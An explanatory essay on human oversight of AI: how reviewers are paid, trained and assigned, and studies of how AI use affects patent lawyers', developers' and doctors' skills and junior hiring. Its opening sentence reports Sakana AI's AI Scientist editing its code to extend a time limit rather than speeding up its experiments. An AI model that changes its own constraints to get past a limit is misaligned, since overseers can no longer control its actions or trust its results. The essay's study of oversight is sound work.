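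When experiments run by the AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI, exceeded a time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who saw only the final results could have missed this, and a pause button would not have helped them. Passi and Singh worry that users then take the blame for failures they had no real way to prevent.

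Article 26 answers part of this criticism because it requires overseers to have competence and authority, not just to be present. But the Act sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. An organisation could appoint someone who has a training certificate and the power to stop the system but notices only 30 per cent of its mistakes, and might never find out.

### Training, pay and assigned reviewers

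The best evidence for training comes from a later version of the aircraft experiment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. After adjustment for other differences, cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. Cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did, so general suspicion of AI advice does not explain the difference.

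West Point teaches its cadets about AI and high-stakes decisions, which may be why they did better than the public. But the cadets were also better at the task, with 77 per cent of practice answers right compared with the public's 52 per cent, and they took the test three years later. Within the combined sample, neither background in AI nor practice score clearly predicted who would follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove the training made the difference. An academy could find out by training randomly chosen cadets first and testing every cadet before training the rest.

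Even a capable overseer needs a reason to look. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that motivating people to check becomes more expensive as AI errors become rarer. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that checking one item costs a reviewer effort worth $1 and always reveals an error if there is one. The employer can't see whether the reviewer checked, only whether something later went wrong, and so pays a sum w for each item that causes no failure. If AI makes an error with probability p, the reviewer will check only if

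w − 1 ≥ (1 − p) × w, which means w ≥ 1 / p

The employer must pay $10 an item when 10 per cent of items contain errors, and $100 an item when 1 per cent do. If each missed error costs the employer $2,000, checking at the 1 per cent rate prevents an average of 0.01 × $2,000 = $20 of damage an item. The employer would then do better to stop paying for checks, even though each check takes only a dollar's worth of effort.

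Real reviewers also have professional pride and a job to keep, so the figures are exaggerated. But one remedy that follows from the model is to let the employer see whether people check. The employer could plant known errors, as the company running the tester study did with dangerous commands. If planted errors raised the share of items with errors to 10 per cent, and the employer withheld payment for any that the reviewer missed, $10 an item would again be enough. The employer could also use the planted errors to measure each reviewer's catch rate. To save effort, Bastani and Cachon also suggest preferring AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look.

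An organisation can also choose who oversees the tool instead of relying on whoever happens to use it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity for which organisations have to designate and train particular people. They would divide oversight among several roles. One person might correct individual outputs, another might look for patterns of error across many cases and have the system changed, and a compliance officer might enforce legal duties.

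If the invented company assigned every piece of AI work to a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of errors, it would catch at least 80 per cent overall, whether novices or experts were keener to use AI. The covariance in the earlier formula would be zero, because the reviewer's catch rate would not vary with how much AI work each user chose to handle. The company could also predict from early trials how many errors would get through after a general release, provided it hired enough reviewers to keep up.

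That condition is expensive to meet, and assigned reviewers have drawbacks too. They did not set the task, so they may not know what the user wanted, and their attention can flag. If they use AI heavily themselves, they may also lose some of the skill they need to review code. Passi and Singh recommend giving overseers time and authority as well as training. A reviewer who must clear 60 pull requests by Friday and cannot hold up a release is unlikely to catch 80 per cent of the problems.

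## Patent lawyers, and how months of AI use change the reviewer

The catch-rate example in the previous section gave every novice and expert a fixed chance of spotting an AI error, but people who work with AI for months may get better or worse at it. To find out, researchers can give AI to randomly chosen people, wait, and then test everyone without it. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) did this with patent lawyers over three months in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*. Autor is an economist at MIT. His six co-authors work for Google, which ran and funded the study and supplied the tool, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*.

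### Better drafts, and a test without AI

A patent application describes an invention and sets out claims, which define what the patent protects. Patent lawyers avoid words like "must" and "essential" because they can narrow a claim unnecessarily. Learning to write claims that hold up in court takes years of supervised practice.

*Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a Korean account of the trial, describes how the lawyers were recruited. The researchers approached 24 firms that do patent work for Google, and 11 joined. The firms nominated 156 lawyers, of whom 133 completed the introductory steps. The researchers randomly gave 90 of them InFlow, an unreleased Google writing tool that could rewrite passages, comment on a draft and look for inconsistencies. The other 43 worked without it until the trial ended. Lawyers with InFlow could also use it in their ordinary work,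 so the results measure the effect of having access to the tool.

After about 10 days and again after about 90, the lawyers drafted part of a patent from notes on a fictional invention. Only those with InFlow could use AI. At the end, all of them also corrected an error-filled AI-generated draft without using AI. Two attorneys from an outside firm graded each piece of work without knowing who had InFlow. The table gives differences measured in standard deviations. The figure for the unaided review comes from a newsletter, The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026).

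| | Advantage of lawyers with access | Finished, with access | Finished, without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft after 10 days | +0.34 | 70 of 90 | 35 of 43 |
| Draft after 90 days | +0.38 | 67 of 90 | 31 of 43 |
| Unaided review after 90 days | +0.32 | 62 of 90 | 29 of 43 |

Junior lawyers, those with less than seven years' experience, gained more than senior ones on the drafts, the familiar levelling effect. But in the unaided review, seniors who had used AI scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who had not, while juniors showed no average gain. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that juniors with access had more strong scores and more low ones. Autor told Fortune that AI is "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer", because only lawyers who already had the foundations improved their underlying skill.

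That conclusion depends on very few people. Only 24 juniors finished the review, 17 with access and 7 without, which leaves 45 seniors with access and 22 without. A rough standard error for the difference between two groups, in standard deviations, is

√(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers with and without access. This gives 0.45 for juniors and 0.26 for seniors. The juniors' true average effect could therefore lie anywhere between about −0.9 and +0.9, a range that includes the seniors' gain. The difference between the two effects, about 0.45, has a standard error of 0.52.

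Adjusting for factors such as experience and law firm can make such estimates more precise, but here the adjustment would have to explain about four-fifths of the variation in scores for the contrast to become statistically significant. That is hardly possible, because the correlation between two graders' marks was only 0.47 to 0.59, which means that grader disagreement alone accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the variation in their averaged marks. The wider spread among juniors is just as uncertain, because the comparison group has only seven members. This trial is therefore weak evidence that beginners learn less from AI than experienced lawyers do, though the idea is plausible.

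The result for all 91 lawyers is more informative. By the same rough method, the effect on unaided review is between about −0.1 and +0.8, so three months with AI probably did not seriously harm the average lawyer's judgement. It is less clear whether AI use improved that judgement, because two things besides chance could explain a gain. On day 90, the lawyers had four hours for the draft and the review together, so those who drafted with AI may have had more time and energy left for reviewing. They had also spent three months reading AI-written text and may have learned its typical faults, which would be a useful skill for an overseer but a narrower one than legal judgement.

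The registered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), called for lawyers to correct sample drafts at the start and the end, and allowed for a sample of up to 350. In Park's list of the tasks, the review comes only at the end. Without an earlier score, a "gain" in judgement means a difference from the lawyers without AI, and nobody can tell how much any one lawyer changed.

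### The lawyers who left

Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that 91 of the 133 lawyers completed everything and 42 did not. Random assignment made the original groups of 90 and 43 comparable, apart from chance differences, but it does not ensure that the remaining 62 and 29 are comparable, because each lawyer decided whether to continue.

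Of the lawyers with access to InFlow, 69 per cent finished the trial, compared with 67 per cent of those without. The similar rates are reassuring, but different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group. Lawyers who struggled with InFlow may have given up, while the busiest and most capable lawyers without it may have preferred to spend the time on their clients.

Suppose the lawyers who left the AI group would have scored half a standard deviation below those who stayed, and those who left the other group would have scored half a standard deviation above. The resulting error is

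0.31 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.5 = 0.32

which is the whole measured advantage in unaided review. If the leavers differed from the stayers in the same direction in both groups, the errors would mostly cancel out.

Some features of the design limit the problem. Autor and colleagues paid lawyers their contracted hourly rate for the tasks, which gave them a reason to stay, and assigned access separately within each firm and experience level. They also counted how many lawyers in each group finished each task, so readers can try a standard correction. At the other group's completion rate, about 61 lawyers with access would have finished instead of 62. The correction therefore removes either the best or the worst scorer from the 62, which shifts the average by only about 0.04.

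But this correction assumes that access affected dropout in one direction only, much like the monotonicity condition for a random offer. That assumption fails if InFlow kept some lawyers in the trial and drove others out. A more direct check would compare the first drafts of lawyers who later left with those of lawyers who stayed, though it would still miss the 28 who did not finish the first draft.

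### Developers learning something new

Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) had far less dropout because its experiment took about an hour. Of the 58 developers invited, 52 supplied usable results. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python code library new to all of them. A random half had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

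Developers who used the assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for those who worked alone. A gap that large would arise by chance in about one in a hundred such experiments. Developers with AI finished about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Four developers without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it, so the group without AI learned more despite completing less. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because people without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them.

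In Shen and Tamkin's pilot rounds on another recruitment site, 35 per cent of the control group used AI despite being told not to. About 25 per cent still used it after stricter warnings, so the researchers moved to a site where they could check screen recordings.

They also used the recordings to sort 24 of the 26 developers with AI by how they had used it.

| Style of use | Developers | Average quiz score |
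|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check the code | 4 | 24% |

The 12 developers in the top three rows averaged 69 per cent, about the same as people without AI, and the other 12 averaged 33 per cent. Because the developers chose their own styles, these averages do not show that AI does no harm to people who ask it for explanations. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, states that the comparison does not establish a causal link.

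The control group can show what is at stake. Quiz scores had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, so if they followed a bell curve, the better half of the developers without AI averaged about

67 + 0.8 × 21 = 84 per cent

The quiz results don't show whether AI lowered the scores of the 12 who asked for explanations. If they were already the better learners, they should be compared with this group, and AI lowered their scores by about 15 points. If they were ordinary learners, AI didn't lower their scores.

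An experiment with law students comes closer to testing the style of use, because the researchers assigned how each student used AI. According to Midwest Frontier AI, about 100 students at the University of Minnesota used it either from the start of a legal problem or only to edit their final answer. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that those who used AI early did better later, even without it. Both groups used AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether either learned more than students who never had it.

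Other experiments that tested people without AI also had conflicting results. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews trials with 1,222 participants in which people who lost their assistant after about ten minutes then solved fewer problems and gave up more often than people who had never had one. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports that in Contractor and Reyes's experiment, access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of this gain remained a week later. Some of the immediate drop after losing a tool may come from annoyance or lack of effort, which is less likely to affect a test a week later.

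### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Shen and Tamkin tested whether people acquire a new skill. Experienced people might also lose skills they already have, and the best-known evidence for this comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and AI can mark suspected ones on the video. Riva and colleagues describe a study at several centres that measured how often doctors found an adenoma in examinations done without AI. The rate fell by about a fifth, from 28.4 per cent before the doctors began using AI routinely to 22.4 per cent afterwards.

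This is a before-and-after comparison, so any other change between the two periods, such as healthier patients, could have contributed to the decline. In an invented example, 60 per cent of patients are older, and doctors find adenomas in 35 per cent of older patients and 18.5 per cent of younger ones, which gives an overall rate of 28.4 per cent. If the doctors' performance stayed the same, the share of older patients would have to drop to 24 per cent for the overall rate to fall to 22.4 per cent. A change in patients could therefore explain part of the decline, but it would have to be very large to explain all of it.

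Doctors may also have been busier in the later period, or looked less carefully because they had got used to relying on the software. Such carelessness would be a harm of AI use, but doctors might correct it within days of losing the tool, whereas a lost skill takes longer to rebuild. Comparing these centres with others that had not yet adopted AI would help to separate the explanations. If detection had fallen by three points there too, only three of the six points could be due to AI.

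The senior lawyers appeared to improve with AI, while the doctors appeared to get worse. One possible reason is that software that marks growths does the searching for the doctor, while a lawyer with a drafting tool still has to read and judge every sentence. No study has tested the two kinds of tool on the same people.

### Where the next reviewers come from

If AI helps experienced people develop judgement more than it helps beginners, today's best overseers will improve while fewer people learn to replace them. Beginners also seem to use AI in ways that give them less practice. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals and found that novices more often copied AI's output or handed over the task, while experts more often steered it and reviewed the result critically. People who worked in ways that preserved their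 understanding tended to get less of the task done, so an employer who rewards finished work may discourage those ways of working.

*The Capability Transfer* (2026) explains why sensible people might still fail to learn. If AI is usually right, accepting its advice is reasonable each time, but someone who always accepts it never gets the practice needed to recognise when it is wrong. Results achieved with AI would not reveal this. For example, the German IT apprentices' scores roughly doubled with ChatGPT, but those scores don't measure whether the apprentices could check its work.

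The number of new reviewers also depends on hiring:

new reviewers = juniors hired × share who stay × share who learn to check

Suppose an industry hires 100 juniors a year, half stay, and 80 per cent of those learn to check well. The industry gains 40 capable reviewers a year. If hiring falls to 80 and the share who learn falls to 60 per cent, while half still stay, it gains 24. That is 40 per cent fewer, although neither change is large by itself.

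Some evidence suggests that hiring is falling. In a 2025 study of résumés and job postings, Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, compared with firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. Lichtinger notes that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a similar pattern. The Signal reports that Stanford's latest payroll data show a 19 per cent employment gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI.

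But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and the adopters may have been about to cut junior hiring anyway. Suppose junior employment falls by 15 per cent at adopters and 5 per cent at other firms. Comparing the two groups would suggest that AI caused a fall of 10 percentage points. If the adopters had hired too many juniors during an earlier boom and would have cut 10 per cent without AI, then AI caused a fall of only 5 points.

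Stable senior employment does not rule out a general hiring freeze, because any freeze affects juniors first. Existing staff keep their jobs and gain experience, but firms hire no new juniors. The American labour market looked rather like this in 2026. Only 1.9 per cent of workers quit in July, according to figures in The Signal, so there were few openings for newcomers. A general freeze would affect firms with and without AI, so it can explain Lichtinger's result only if it affected the firms using AI more. It is a more serious problem for interpreting the low overall number of entry-level jobs.

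Employers' explanations don't settle whether AI is reducing employment. *The Capability Transfer* reports that AI was the leading stated reason for announced US job cuts for five months in a row to July 2026, but total announced cuts were 41 per cent lower than in 2025 and announced hiring was 37 per cent higher. Companies may also prefer to blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found no difference in hours between workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and those that did not. However, they followed people who already had jobs, so they could not see positions that firms never filled.

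Economics offers a small test. Its research assistants do work that AI can now do, such as cleaning data and writing code, and many go on to become economists. Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, examined the acknowledgements of 11,718 working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The share thanking an assistant fell only from 40 per cent before ChatGPT to 37 per cent afterwards. Outside the series on statistical methods, the fall was not concentrated where authors said they had used AI. In the methods series, 2 of 28 papers in 2026 thanked an assistant, while 8 disclosed AI use. Wallsten found this extreme case after looking through every field, so it may be partly due to chance.

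Acknowledgements are also a late signal, since papers appear long after the work on them is done. A shortage of reviewers would take even longer to notice, because a law firm that stopped hiring beginners at the end of 2026 would keep producing lawyers with seven years' experience until about 2033.
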